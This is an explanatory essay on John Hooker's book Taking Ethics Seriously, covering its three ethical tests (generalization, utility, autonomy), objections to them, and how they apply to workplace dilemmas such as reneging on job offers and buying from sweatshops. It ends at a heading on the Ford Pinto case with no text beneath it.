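# John Hooker's Taking Ethics Seriously (2018): argument, cases and reception

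## What kind of book is it, and how was it received?

*Taking Ethics Seriously* (2018), subtitled *Why Ethics Is an Essential Tool for the Modern Workplace*, is a book on practical ethics by John Hooker, a philosopher and operations researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Hooker wrote it for general readers and argues that people can settle ethical questions by reasoning. He sets three conditions that any ethical action must meet, which concern how general its reasons are, how much benefit it produces and whether it respects other people's autonomy. He spends most of the rest of the book applying these conditions to dilemmas from work and daily life, and the last chapter covers artificial intelligence.

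### The author and the edition

Hooker has a doctorate in philosophy from Vanderbilt University (1974) and a second doctorate from the University of Tennessee (1984). The encyclopedia.com entry *Hooker, John 1949–* gives the subject of the second as management science, while Carnegie Mellon University's faculty page, *John Hooker*, gives it as operations research. Both names refer to much the same field, the mathematics of finding the best plan when time, money or equipment is short. Hooker has used it to schedule factory cranes and home hospice care, and won a lifetime prize for work on optimization.

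Hooker has held two chairs at Carnegie Mellon, one in operations research, where he is now emeritus, and one in business ethics and social responsibility. He published on essences and on idealism in philosophy journals in the 1970s, and later founded the *Journal of Business Ethics Education*. Its first volume includes his article on the case against teaching business ethics, subtitled "A study in bad arguments". An earlier book, *Business Ethics as Rational Choice*, covers related topics. Readers who know his work on optimization will probably find the design of *Taking Ethics Seriously* familiar, because Hooker first sets the conditions that a solution has to satisfy, then checks candidate actions against them.

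Catalogs give different publishers and dates for the book. The German bookseller Schweitzer lists a 232-page hardback from CRC Press, dated 15 March 2018, while O'Reilly, an online learning platform, lists an e-book from Productivity Press, dated April 2018. The dates belong to different formats; Booktopia, an Australian bookseller, lists the hardcover in March and the electronic text on 9 April. CRC Press and Productivity Press are both imprints of Taylor & Francis, and Routledge, another part of the group, lists them together on its website.

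The first two of the book's fourteen chapters cover preliminaries, and the next two cover generalization and utility. Chapter 5 turns to everyday dilemmas because Hooker wants readers to practice on small cases that don't engage their emotions or egos before they face cases that do. He then returns to theory with moral agency and autonomy in Chapter 6 and virtue ethics, the tradition that asks what kind of person to be, in Chapter 7. Chapters 8 to 13 cover buying and selling, education, job hunting, conduct on the job, organizational policy and medicine, and Chapter 14 covers artificial intelligence. Many of the cases came from Hooker's students and from people who attended his professional workshops.

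### Why a workplace would need ethics

The first chapter, which is available in full in Perlego's e-book edition, opens at an airport gate. Hooker holds a boarding pass for Zone 2 and watches a suspiciously large crowd board with Zone 1, most of them hauling bulky suitcases. He glimpses a few of their passes, which aren't for Zone 1. He then imagines interviewing the early boarders, who say that the airline should enforce its own rules, that it caused the scramble for overhead space by charging for checked bags, and that they have as much right to that space as the next passenger. He takes a similar dispute, about reclining seats, from an online forum. Hooker asks whether people who can't agree on how to board a plane can agree on what to do about wealth inequality or immigration.

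The passengers in these quarrels all have arguments, but they lack a shared way of telling good ones from bad. Hooker thinks this is dangerous because modern life depends on cooperation as well as on physical infrastructure. A power grid works only because countless people cooperate to finance, build and maintain it, and Hooker reckons the physical systems would collapse within an hour if the cooperation stopped. Engineers know how to make the parts of a physical system fit together, but the parts of a social system are people, who must themselves know how to work together. Some of this knowledge is technical, such as how to assess a loan application. The rest concerns ground rules, such as how much to disclose in a negotiation, when an employer may fire someone, and what a factory may release into a river. For Hooker, ethics is the field that guides people to agreement on such rules.

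This is a good argument that we need agreement, but Hooker wants more than that. Drivers agree to keep to one side of the road without doing any moral philosophy, and a society can function for generations under rules that treat some of its members terribly. Hooker seems aware of this, since he asks for *rational* consensus and expects ethics to judge the rules as well as supply them. But then the comparison with engineering mostly shows why a method for reaching rational agreement would be worth having. The later chapters have to show that such a method exists.

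Hooker gives two reasons why lawyers and legislators can't do the job of ethics. First, somebody has to decide which laws are just, and that is an ethical question. Second, the law is slow and expensive. A lawsuit takes months of evidence-gathering and sometimes years to resolve, so courts can deal with only the worst conduct, and even that overloads them. Everything else, he argues, depends on people voluntarily following norms they find reasonable. It is hard to dispute that the law is slow and expensive, but habit and fear for one's reputation presumably account for some of that compliance, along with any reasoning about what is right.

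Hooker's most contestable claim in the chapter is that when people behave unethically at work, it is more often than not because they can't identify and defend the right course. People at his workshops tend to be impatient with the analysis and want to know how to handle unscrupulous bosses and coworkers, but he thinks they have misjudged the problem. His evidence is Dennis Gioia, a manager at Ford who supported the company's decision not to fix the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a rear-end collision. Gioia had gone into the industry hoping to do some good, and drove a Pinto himself. After leaving Ford he taught the case to business students and kept defending the decision for several years before he changed his mind. Hooker finds no clear reasons for this change of mind in the article Gioia wrote about the affair, and infers that Gioia had no solid rational basis for either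 position.

One manager's example can't show what happens "more often than not", and Hooker doesn't count cases in the chapter. People also change their minds for decent reasons that they never write down. The example does support the narrower claim that a conscientious and well-informed person can face a grave decision, and teach it for years, without being able to say why one answer is right. That claim may be all Hooker needs. Better character would not have helped Gioia much. Hooker grants that the organizational and psychological pressures Gioia describes also matter, but says that nobody can shape an organization toward ethical choices without knowing which choices those are.

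Chapter 2 turns to popular beliefs that, in Hooker's view, stop people from looking for reasons. O'Reilly's *Myths and Misconceptions* reproduces the chapter's opening, where Hooker first attacks the belief that ethics exists to judge our moral worth. He leaves that judgment to a higher power, if there is one. Rejecting this belief is useful in practice, because people who hear an analysis of their conduct as a verdict on their character will start defending themselves and stop thinking.

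Hooker also disputes the belief that ethics is only a matter of opinion. In Chapter 1, he explains that few people have seen a rigorous ethical argument, so they suppose there aren't any. The publisher's description on the CRC Press website compares ethics with mathematics. Mathematicians settle disputes using accepted forms of proof, such as proof by contradiction, and tests of consistency would settle disputes in ethics in the same way. The comparison illustrates what success would look like, but it can't show that ethics has achieved it, since mathematicians agreed on their forms of proof long ago and people who disagree about ethics have not yet agreed on Hooker's.

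### Duty, consequences and the method Hooker rejects

Hooker draws most of his material from two traditions in moral philosophy, deontological ethics and utilitarianism. Deontological ethics takes its name from the Greek word for duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that deontologists judge a choice by something other than the state of affairs it brings about, and that the most familiar kind hold that some choices are wrong however good the results. Utilitarians judge an act only by its results, and consider the right act to be the one that produces the most welfare. Jeremy Bentham, the first utilitarian, understood welfare as pleasure and the avoidance of pain for as many people as possible.

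A stock example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Transplant, illustrates the difference between utilitarianism and deontology. Five of a surgeon's patients will die unless they receive new organs, and one healthy patient could supply them all. If the decision has no other effects, a utilitarian who judges each act by its results seems committed to telling the surgeon to kill the healthy patient. A deontologist forbids it. Critics also object that utilitarianism is too demanding, because it leaves people hardly any room to favor their own projects or families.

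Hooker draws on both deontology and utilitarianism, and his idea of deontology makes the two easier to combine. He associates the tradition with Immanuel Kant and describes it as deriving duties from the logical structure of action, so that certain acts are wrong because the reasons for them are inconsistent. The same procedure might also produce a duty to do good. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, a paper from late 2018, Hooker considers someone who values happiness for its own sake. He argues that this person can't consistently hold that only their own happiness is valuable, because what is rational for one person is rational for all. Utilitarianism thus enters the book as a requirement of consistency, and Hooker can use it without accepting that only results matter.

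The third term, reflective equilibrium, is a method that Hooker defines his own approach against. The political philosopher John Rawls proposed it, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy today. The thinker starts with considered judgments, those made when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain, and looks for general principles that explain them. Where a judgment and a principle clash, the thinker revises one of them. Someone who believes that promises always bind, and also that it is fine to miss a lunch date to help at a car crash, can either add an exception to the principle or give up the judgment and keep the lunch date. In the "wide" version the thinker also weighs rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. The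 process ends when principles and judgments agree.

Hooker objects, in part of one sentence in Chapter 1, that the method cannot resolve fundamentally differing intuitions. Two people with opposed convictions about, say, killing to save lives could each carefully adjust their views until they were coherent and still disagree, and the method offers no way to decide which of them should change their mind. That would be a serious failing for Hooker, who wants ethics to produce agreement. He also worries about rationalization. People are very good at it, and an argument that convinces its author may not persuade someone with a different outlook. So he wants people to agree on a few basic principles before they discuss any particular issue, and then to keep to them even when they dislike the outcome.

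The objection has some merit. According to the encyclopedia, a principle influences reflective equilibrium only through the judgments of the person deliberating, so even the most elegant theory has no effect if that person isn't persuaded. Hooker is not the only philosopher with doubts. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on method in moral philosophy, Suikkanen holds that reflective equilibrium has limits but insists that this doesn't make every other way of doing ethics equally good.

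Defenders of the method can answer that Rawls allowed for radical changes of mind. He called even firm convictions "provisional fixed points", so two people who start far apart may converge after hearing the arguments. Hooker can still fairly ask what happens when they don't converge.

A more awkward reply is that Hooker is already using reflective equilibrium, but has declared some of his judgments immune from revision. Rawls's method includes judgments at every level of generality, up to "formal and abstract conditions on moral conceptions", and Hooker's bedrock principles look very much like those conditions.

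The dispute is then over whether any principle can be exempted from revision in advance. Defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly refuse to exempt even consistency, because they think reflection has to work out what counts as consistent or justified. Hooker needs consistency to be exempt. This seems reasonable for bare logical consistency, since someone who doesn't mind contradicting themselves is no longer taking part in the argument anyway. But his principles require more, such as consistency between a person's reasons and a world in which everyone with those reasons acts as that person does. Someone could apparently reject this requirement without contradiction, which would leave Hooker in the kind of impasse he complains of. His case therefore depends heavily on how well he can derive the principles from the nature of action, as he says he can.

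Hooker is modest about what his principles can deliver. He warns that they don't produce right answers mechanically. They are requirements that a valid argument must satisfy, and people still have to construct the arguments. He doesn't claim to give the final answer on any dilemma. He also keeps almost entirely to the Western tradition, although he has lived and worked in ten countries and does research on other traditions, because explaining the cultural background would have taken a far longer book. That is a fair reason not to cover Confucian or Buddhist ethics, but the omission is a little hard to square with the foundation he claims. If the principles follow from the structure of action itself, they should bind people everywhere, and readers outside the West might like to see that shown.

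### Reception

The book has attracted some friendly notice and, as far as the public record goes, little close criticism.

The *Blue Heron Journal* printed a short notice recommending *Taking Ethics Seriously*. The reviewer sets the book against a background of angry tweets and criminal convictions, calls it "refreshingly useful", and mainly praises the cases. She or he singles out the boarding question and one from Chapter 5 about a boss's travel expenses, which Hooker treats as a small act of internal whistleblowing, then lists others on matters such as surge pricing and advertising drugs to the public. The notice recommends the book to senior executives, organizational psychologists and students of business ethics, and suggests it for book clubs and team meetings. The reviewer also welcomes a logical framework with "somewhat predictable outcomes", which is slightly more than Hooker promises,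 but doesn't examine whether the framework is sound.

Hooker also discussed the book on the Smart People Podcast. The program's notes repeat the publisher's description of the book, so they don't show what the hosts thought of it. The hosts asked what "ethics" means, how Hooker came to care about teaching it, and what people lose by not taking it seriously. They also asked how people could reach an agreement about ethics that works for an entire culture, which is close to the difficulty Hooker raises against reflective equilibrium.

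There is little evidence of how specialists regard the book. Detailed reviews by moral philosophers are hard to find, as are citation counts and figures for its use in courses other than Hooker's own.

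## What tests must an action pass?

Hooker derives his tests from the premises that reason is universal and that people have reasons for what they do. He begins Chapter 3, *The Generalization Principle*, with the claim that to act ethically is to act rationally. An action is rational in his sense when it has a coherent rationale, which consists of the reasons the agent takes to justify it. Economists, by contrast, usually have rational self-interest in mind. He gives shorter versions of the argument in a 2018 essay and in papers with Tae Wan Kim, who teaches ethics at Carnegie Mellon's business school, and Thomas Donaldson of the University of Pennsylvania.

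### Why reasons have to be coherent

The idea that people act for reasons raises an old problem about free will. In the essay *Doing Ethics with Our Brains*, Hooker grants that physical and biological causes determine human behavior just as they determine a bumblebee's. When someone in an MRI scanner decides to move a finger, the operators can see the brain making the decision before the person is aware of it. If our brains decide before we are aware of deciding, it isn't obvious what role is left for ethics.

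Hooker defines free action using the dual standpoint, an idea he traces to Kant. Behavior is free action if we can explain it both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasoning. A bee's buzzing and a hiccup have only the first kind of explanation. Someone who holds their breath to stop the hiccups is acting, because we can also cite their reasoning that hiccups are annoying and people often say this works, so it's worth a try. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim add that these reasons needn't be good, only coherent enough to explain why the person did it.

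Reasons in this sense differ from psychological causes. Hooker and Kim imagine a driver who avoids a bridge after a serious accident there. If the driver reasons that crossing it would be unpleasant because it makes them nervous, avoiding the bridge is an action, even if the bridge is as safe as any other route. If the driver just steers away without thinking of a reason, the memory of the accident is only a cause.

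Hooker argues that the reasons for an action must be coherent, because self-contradictory reasons don't explain anything. Without coherent reasons, only the physical explanation remains, so the person has merely behaved, and the behavior is "ethically equivalent to a twitch". Ethical principles are the conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent, so an unethical action is, strictly speaking, not an action at all.

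These conditions get their content from the universality of reason. Whether a reason is valid can't depend on who has it, so if my reasons justify an act for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Hooker admits that he may not *know* this, but says that all of science relies on it as a working hypothesis. That seems fair, but each test also needs a further step, and most of the problems are in those steps. Hooker and Kim also concede that the dual standpoint may not fully solve the problem of free will. They don't argue for it in full, but invite readers to accept it and see what happens. This is a reasonable way to present a theory, but readers can decline the invitation without contradicting themselves.

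### Generalization

Hooker likes to ask his students why it is wrong to cheat on an exam, and says that in many years of teaching he has never met one who could tell him. Some say that you might get into trouble or end up unqualified for your career. But most of them still think cheating is wrong when cheaters get away with it or the exam has nothing to do with anyone's career.

Hooker's own explanation starts with the cheat's reasons. Suppose a student cheats because they want a good job, a good grade will help them get one, and they can get away with it. Since reason is universal, the student must grant that these reasons justify cheating for everyone who has them. The student also knows that if all those people acted on them, either cheating would become general practice and grades would mean nothing, or the school would crack down and nobody would get away with it. In both cases the student's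 reasons would no longer hold. So the student treats the reasons as good enough to justify cheating while relying on other people not to act on them.

This violates the generalization principle, which requires that an agent be able to believe rationally that their reasons are consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Applying the principle doesn't require predicting that others will follow the cheat's example. It also differs from the familiar complaint "what if everyone did that?", which is usually about how bad the results would be. A harmful act passes this test if its reasons would still apply when everyone who had them acted on them, so Hooker has to rely on the other tests to rule it out.

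The contested step is from "these reasons would justify anyone" to what Hooker and Kim call a choice for all agents. A chess player can accept that her opponent has excellent reasons to attack her king without deciding that he should do it. Similarly, the cheat might say that anyone in the same position would be justified in cheating, but be glad that most people are too timid to do it. Hooker gets a contradiction only if the cheat is choosing for all agents, and universality alone doesn't seem to establish that.

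The test may also rule out innocent plans. Someone who eats dinner at six because the restaurant is quiet then would find it packed if everyone who wanted a quiet table came at six. Hooker could reply that the diner's full reasons include not minding an early dinner, and that few people share them. That is probably right, but it makes the plan's ethical status depend on how many people happen not to mind eating early.

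### Utility

People do most things as a means to something else, and Hooker thinks this chain must end in something the agent values for its own sake, such as happiness. He calls this utility and argues that, because reason is universal, the agent must value it no matter who enjoys it. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) concludes that the agent must pursue utility in a way that any agent would rationally choose. Utilitarians propose to do this by maximizing expected utility, which is the total utility of everyone affected, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

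The utilitarian principle therefore becomes another condition on the agent's reasoning. The agent must be able to believe rationally that no alternative would produce more expected utility, counting only alternatives that pass the other two tests. A doctor who prescribes the best treatment on the evidence passes even if the patient has a freak reaction, because the test concerns expected utility rather than the actual outcome. Facts about other people still matter. In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson give the example of a driver who pulls out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. This can be acceptable where other drivers expect it and make room, but elsewhere it risks an accident, and waiting produces more utility.

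Utility thus ranks below generalization and autonomy, because it only chooses among the options they leave open. In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) explain why they don't weigh the three against each other. They imagine a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison for fraud, because this will satisfy the media and lift the share price. If respect for autonomy were worth a fixed number of points, the gains of enough stockholders could always outweigh it. The number could rise with the number of stockholders, but it is hard to see why the value of the manager's autonomy should depend on how many people stand to gain from violating it. The same ranking would forbid the surgeon to kill in Transplant, since Kim and colleagues list murder among the extreme violations of autonomy.

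The derivation has a gap. An egoist can accept that reason is universal and conclude that each person should pursue *their own* happiness. That rule is the same for everybody, but it doesn't lead to concern for total happiness. Hooker replies that whatever makes happiness valuable can't depend on whose it is, but the egoist denies this.

Kim and colleagues point out the other gap themselves. Even if everyone's happiness counts, adding it up is only one way to count it. One could instead make the worst-off person as well off as possible, in the manner of Rawls, or combine the two aims, as Hooker and H. P. Williams have done in a mathematical model. Kim and colleagues treat the simple sum as close enough to the rational choice for many practical purposes. This may well be true, but it is a judgment about convenience, and a person who prefers Rawls's rule hasn't made a logical error.

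### Autonomy

The third test, the autonomy principle, applies to action plans. Because people act for reasons, their decisions come with conditions, and an action plan is a decision together with its conditions. For example, someone who crosses the street to catch a bus has decided to cross if they want the bus, it stops on the far side, and the road is clear. The principle says that agents must not choose an action plan if it would be irrational for them to deny that it interferes with another agent's action plan.

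Hooker's argument for the autonomy principle again relies on universality. Suppose I violate your autonomy for certain reasons. You could conceivably have the same reasons to violate mine, so I am endorsing the violation of my own autonomy in that case. I am then deciding not to do what I decide to do, which is a contradiction.

The conditions in a plan explain why some coercion is harmless. If I grab your arm and pull you back when the road is clear, I interfere with your plan to cross. If I pull you out of the path of a car you haven't noticed, I don't interfere, because you never planned to cross in front of a car. Hooker and Kim assume the notion of interference is clear enough for practical purposes and don't analyze it further. They stipulate that it is one-directional, so your crossing the street doesn't interfere with my pulling you off it.

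Informed consent works in the same way. Suppose a patient who plans to travel next month signs a release for surgery, knowing that complications could follow. The patient's plan is now "if there are no complications, then travel next month", so a surgeon whose operation leads to complications hasn't interfered with it. This requires that giving consent is itself a coherent action plan and that the patient has realistic alternatives to giving it.

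Under a further rule, the interference principle, coercion that prevents *only* unethical behavior doesn't violate autonomy. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* gives the example of a companion who grabs your arm as you try to steal someone's phone. This doesn't violate your autonomy, because theft normally fails the generalization test and so isn't an exercise of agency. Locking you in a closet to stop you from falsifying your tax return does violate your autonomy, even though tax evasion is unethical, because it also prevents you from doing many ethical things.

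The interference principle may permit more interference than Hooker would like. In applying it, Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it fails either the generalization test or the utilitarian test. So if a friend plans to donate to a decent charity when a better one is available, someone who blocks only that donation apparently doesn't violate the friend's autonomy. Blocking it may be wrong on other grounds, such as deception. But most people's plans usually fail to maximize utility, and a principle of autonomy should presumably protect some of them.

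Some acts are sure to interfere with someone's plans, but not with any particular person's. If I throw a bomb into a crowd, I may not be sure of injuring any one individual. Hooker therefore extends the principle to joint autonomy, under which an action plan is wrong if it conflicts with a set of other people's plans that are consistent with one another. He argues that anyone who chooses an action plan is in effect legislating for everyone, and that a rational set of rules for everyone can't contain rules that interfere with each other. Hooker also uses joint autonomy to judge when it is right to restrain someone.

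The publisher's description says that this theory leads to a novel solution of the trolley dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it toward one. Kim and colleagues discuss a similar driving case, in which a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Not braking violates the pedestrian's autonomy, because the pedestrian will certainly die or suffer serious injury. If the driver brakes, the car behind might crash. Braking still passes the test, because the driver can rationally believe that a crash is avoidable, even if avoiding it is improbable, so the driver should brake. Kim and colleagues say that this isn't a trolley case, because braking doesn't necessarily cause an accident.

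Their verdict is sensible for two cars, but their reasoning is worrying. If the vehicle behind were a full bus and a deadly crash were very likely, though not certain, braking would still pass the autonomy test and failing to brake would still fail it. The danger to the passengers would not be considered, because utility only matters when more than one option has passed.

### Why there is no test of character

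Hooker doesn't add a test based on virtue ethics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) contrasts a utilitarian, who would help someone in need because it maximizes well-being, with a virtue ethicist, who would help because it is charitable or benevolent. In Chapter 7, *Virtue Ethics*, Hooker says virtue ethics is not part of his framework, and expects some natural law theorists to throw the book in the trash. The exclusion is consistent with how he derives his tests. They are conditions for a set of reasons to be coherent, and "it would be benevolent" is one more reason to be tested. He has less basis for ruling out a different fourth test. In the essay, he writes that an agent with coherent reasons is acting ethically, but Kim and colleagues allow that the three tests may not be sufficient.

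### Objections

Rules derived from consistency alone may seem too rigid for real life. The standard example is Anne Frank, whose family hid from the Nazis in an Amsterdam office building. When the police asked where the family was, employees there lied and said they didn't know. If everyone lied, nobody would believe the lies, so the generalization principle seems to condemn their lie.

Hooker replies that the critics haven't looked at the reason for this lie, which was to keep the family's whereabouts from the police. If everyone with that reason lied, the police probably wouldn't believe any of them, but still wouldn't know where the family was. The lie would still serve its purpose, so it passes the test. Lying merely because deception is convenient fails the test, since that works only if the other person believes the lie.

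This is a good answer to the charge of rigidity, but it covers only lies that work without being believed. Suppose an employee had told the police that the family had left for Switzerland, hoping they would call off a search. If everyone who hid refugees told such stories, the police would ignore them and search anyway. This lie seems to fail the generalization test, although it is no worse than the other. The interference principle doesn't help, because it qualifies only the autonomy test.

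A critic may also suspect that any act will pass if the agent describes their reasons narrowly enough. Hooker and Kim's example is an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with the boss and turns on the siren to get through heavy traffic. Described this way, the plan is generalizable, because ambulance drivers are rarely late for appointments with their bosses. Even if they all used the siren when they were, other motorists would keep making way for sirens and the city wouldn't bother to crack down.

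Hooker and Kim answer that an action plan must be as general as the agent's real reasons. Suppose the same driver is late to pick up the kids from day care after trouble starting the engine. If the driver would use the siren then too, or has no reason not to, the boss and the traffic were never essential to the plan. The real plan is to use the siren whenever it is important to be on time and the driver can get away with it. If all ambulance drivers did that, the city would start monitoring them.

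The reply works well against people who invent a narrow rule to excuse themselves, but less well against someone whose unusual reasons are sincere. Kim and colleagues note that a shoplifter may also rely on beliefs that they won't feel guilty afterward, that the shop can easily bear the loss and that no employee will get into trouble. A thief who sincerely held enough such scruples might have reasons so rare that shops would never respond to them. The test also depends on people being honest about what they would do in other cases, and Hooker stresses how good we are at rationalizing.

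The deepest objection is that wrongdoers plainly act for reasons. An embezzler may plan for months, and we understand why they stole. It is also unclear how anyone could blame them if their conduct is only a twitch.

Hooker can say that in such a case we understand the embezzler's motives, which are psychological causes rather than reasons. But he also says that reasons needn't be good, only coherent enough to explain the act. The embezzler's reasons meet that standard unless we also require that they hold up when everyone acts on them, and it is far from clear that an explanation of one person's act has to meet that requirement.

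As for blame, a person who hiccups is still an agent, according to Hooker and Kim, because they are capable of action. So should be the embezzler, who could have acted and didn't. The publisher also promises an account of responsibility that is "both practical and theoretically satisfying". Hooker needs blame less than most moralists do, since he regards ethics as a tool for negotiation and leaves judgments of moral worth to others. He could hold that the question after a wrong is what we may do about it, which the three tests can address. This would be practical, but it wouldn't show that the embezzler deserves anything.

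Hooker could also give up the claim that wrongdoers don't act. Kim and colleagues already word the autonomy principle so that it protects only *ethical* action plans. Under that wording, we may still grab the thief's arm even if the thief has a plan. But Hooker would then lose his answer to why people should be ethical, which is that unless they are, they aren't acting at all.

The philosopher David Enoch attacks this kind of answer in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), though his targets are other philosophers who derive norms from the nature of action. Even if they are right that an agent must meet certain standards, Enoch argues, someone could be happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent that doesn't meet those standards. Such a person would need a reason to be an agent instead, and the definition of agency can't provide one. Likewise, the exam cheat could accept that cheating was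 mere behavior, not action, and still enjoy the job.

The usual defense is that agency is inescapable, because anyone who asks why they should be an agent is already looking for reasons. This works fairly well if agency only requires responding to reasons, but less well for Hooker's stricter definition. On his account, people stop being agents whenever they cheat on an exam, even though they go on deliberating much as before.

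Others still think it is worth trying to derive moral principles from agency, as Hooker does. In *The Ethics of Agency*, Smith (2025) derives two, one close to deontology and one close to consequentialism. Smith holds that we have to weigh them against each other, whereas Hooker ranks his.

### The earlier textbook

Hooker had set out much of this framework eight years earlier in *Business Ethics as Rational Choice* (2010), a textbook for business ethics courses that Pearson published with a copyright date of 2011. Its second chapter is called "Conditions for Rational Choice" and its third covers distributive justice and autonomy. The book is 120 pages long and has 106 exercises and 29 business dilemmas instead of full-length case studies. It ends with an introduction to cross-cultural ethics.

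In *Taking Ethics Seriously*, Hooker gives generalization and utility a chapter each and pairs autonomy with moral agency rather than with distributive justice. The cases are no longer only for business students. New chapters cover medicine, education and artificial intelligence, and the chapter on cross-cultural ethics is gone. The book also opens with chapters for general readers on why ethics matters and what people get wrong about it.

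## How do the tests settle real dilemmas?

Hooker compares going straight to immigration or gun rights to jumping from 2 + 2 = 4 to integral calculus. So the practice cases in Chapter 5, *Everyday Dilemmas*, include boarding a plane, trading in a damaged car, correcting a cashier's error in your favor and fibbing to keep a birthday party secret. Many of the book's cases come from his students and workshops, so they are probably messier than the examples philosophers invent.

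In the first chapter of Perlego's edition, Hooker says that an argument counts only if it shows that an action passes or fails one of the three tests, however convincing it may otherwise sound. This rule alone excludes much of what people say in these disputes.

### Boarding early and reclining a seat

The early boarders' complaints about baggage fees and lax enforcement don't bear on any of the tests, so they don't count under Hooker's rule. He gives no verdict on the boarders in Chapter 1, but readers can work one out.

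Suppose a passenger boards early because they want space for a bag, early boarders usually find it, and the gate agent isn't checking. If everyone with these reasons boarded early, either the whole crowd would go at once and nobody would gain anything, or the agent would start checking. Either way the reasons would no longer hold, so boarding early fails the generalization test in the same way as cheating on an exam. It probably passes the autonomy test, because other passengers presumably plan to stow their bags *if there is room*, and full bins don't interfere with that plan.

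The verdict depends on most people who want the space waiting their turn. On Hooker's flight many of them apparently didn't, and boarding early still worked. If nearly everyone with these reasons for boarding early already does so, and it still works, the plan seems to be generalizable. Under the test, jumping the line would then be wrong on an orderly flight and permissible on a chaotic one. Perhaps nobody owes much to a system that has already collapsed, but it is odd for a duty to lapse because enough people ignore it.

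Reclining an airline seat, another Chapter 5 case, comes out differently. The seat still goes back when everyone else reclines, so the plan is generalizable. The person behind may want to use a laptop, but anyone who books an economy seat knows that the one in front reclines, and their plans presumably allow for it. That leaves utility, which depends on the flight, so there is no general right to recline and no general rule that reclining is rude. Reclining overnight in front of someone who is asleep probably does more good than harm, while reclining at noon into a tall person's knees probably doesn't.

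### Going back on a job offer

One dilemma is whether to back out of a job one has accepted when a better offer arrives. *Reneging* (Murphy 2009) cites a 2006 study by Chao and Gardner of 10,000 young adults, in which 44 percent said they would have no problem telling the first company they had changed their mind and 32 percent disagreed.

Accepting a job is a promise, and Hooker treats breaking promises as unethical. Reneging when a better offer comes along fails his generalization test. Accepting an offer secures the job because the employer then stops looking, which employers do because other candidates keep their word. If everyone who had accepted a job dropped it for a better one, employers would keep interviewing, and accepting would no longer secure the job.

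This is a better argument than the one about boarding, but it also depends on a prediction. Employers might keep a second candidate in reserve and carry on much as before. The survey can't settle this, because many of the people who say they would renege will never get a better offer at the right moment. To finish applying the test, someone would have to find out how employers respond where reneging is common.

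The result also depends on the candidate's reasons. Suppose a candidate withdraws because a parent has fallen ill and needs care at home. Few people have that reason in the weeks after accepting a job, so employers could still trust acceptances even if everyone who had it withdrew. The withdrawal passes the test because such emergencies are rare. Most of us would also excuse the candidate, but we would more naturally do so because the parent's illness is serious.

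### How much honesty can cost

Chapter 5 also includes the case of a boss who claims illegitimate travel expenses. Suppose an employee has noticed, the sums are small, and people who report such claims tend to lose their jobs.

Keeping quiet about a boss's travel expense fraud seems to pass the first two tests. If every employee in this position kept quiet to protect their job, keeping quiet would still protect it, so the plan is generalizable unless the employee has promised to report fraud. The boss, not the employee, interferes with the company's plan to pay only for business travel. The decision then depends on utility, and the employee's own losses count as much as anyone else's. Losing a livelihood is worse than a company losing a few hundred dollars, so the employee may stay silent. If there is a safe way to report, or the fraud is large enough to threaten other people's jobs, silence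 is no longer permissible. The utilitarian test therefore limits the employee's sacrifice in this case, although critics often say utilitarianism demands too much.

The case is harder if the boss asks the employee to sign a false statement that the trips were for business. The lie works only if the accountants believe it. An employee who signs because it is convenient fails the generalization test, since the accountants would stop trusting signatures if everyone signed falsely for convenience. A threat of being fired is a much less common reason to sign. If few bosses make such threats, the accountants could keep trusting signatures even if every threatened employee gave in, so the lie would pass the test.

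So the tests probably limit how much a person must give up to be honest, but the limit oddly depends on how common such threats are. If they became common, the same lie to save the same job would fail the tests. Employees in a corrupt industry would then have a stricter duty of honesty than employees in a decent one, even though they are under more pressure and have a harder time finding an honest employer.

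### Buying from sweatshops

Hooker also discusses companies that buy their products from sweatshops. Defenders point out that most of the workers chose these jobs, often because their other options were worse.

A company that buys from a sweatshop to get cheap shirts can still get them if its competitors do the same, so buying this way probably passes the generalization test. The purchase may also increase utility if the factory pays better than other local work. But the company has to compare the purchase with its other options, such as paying a little more per shirt for safer conditions. Both comparisons require facts about local wages and jobs.

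The autonomy test is more troublesome. A low wage alone doesn't interfere with anyone's plans, but an owner who knows that the machines will maim some of the workers does interfere, unless the workers have consented to the danger. As with the surgical patient, consent requires realistic alternatives. The defenders' best point, that the workers have nothing better, is therefore also evidence that they haven't consented. Utility only ranks the options that pass the other tests, so the workers' gains can't justify the factory if it fails the autonomy test. So Hooker's tests might forbid a purchase that every worker there wants to go ahead. Whether they do depends on how bad an alternative must be before it stops being realistic, and people who disagree about sweatshops will probably disagree about that too.

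Other critics of sweatshops reach a similar conclusion without Hooker's tests. In *Rethinking a Defense of Sweatshops*, Viner (2019) replies to Benjamin Powell's book *Out of Poverty*. Using examples called "bullying" and "half rescue", Viner argues that sweatshop employees don't get the minimal treatment that everyone deserves as a person.

### The range of the other cases

The rest of the book covers study drugs, résumé padding, sexual harassment, price gouging, manipulative advertising, online privacy and content, vaccine refusal and decisions at the end of life. Hooker keeps a larger collection of dilemmas on his blog, *Ethical Decisions*, where people can post their own anonymously or help with other people's. In his essay, he uses privacy and content to show why gut feeling isn't enough, since people have different gut feelings about which videos YouTube should take down and how much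 personal data Facebook should collect or sell. He is right, but the facts in these cases are also hard to get. Two people who accept all three tests would know what they needed to find out, but they could still disagree about whether users who click "agree" have consented to anything, or about what would happen if every website sold as much data as it could.

### The Ford Pinto

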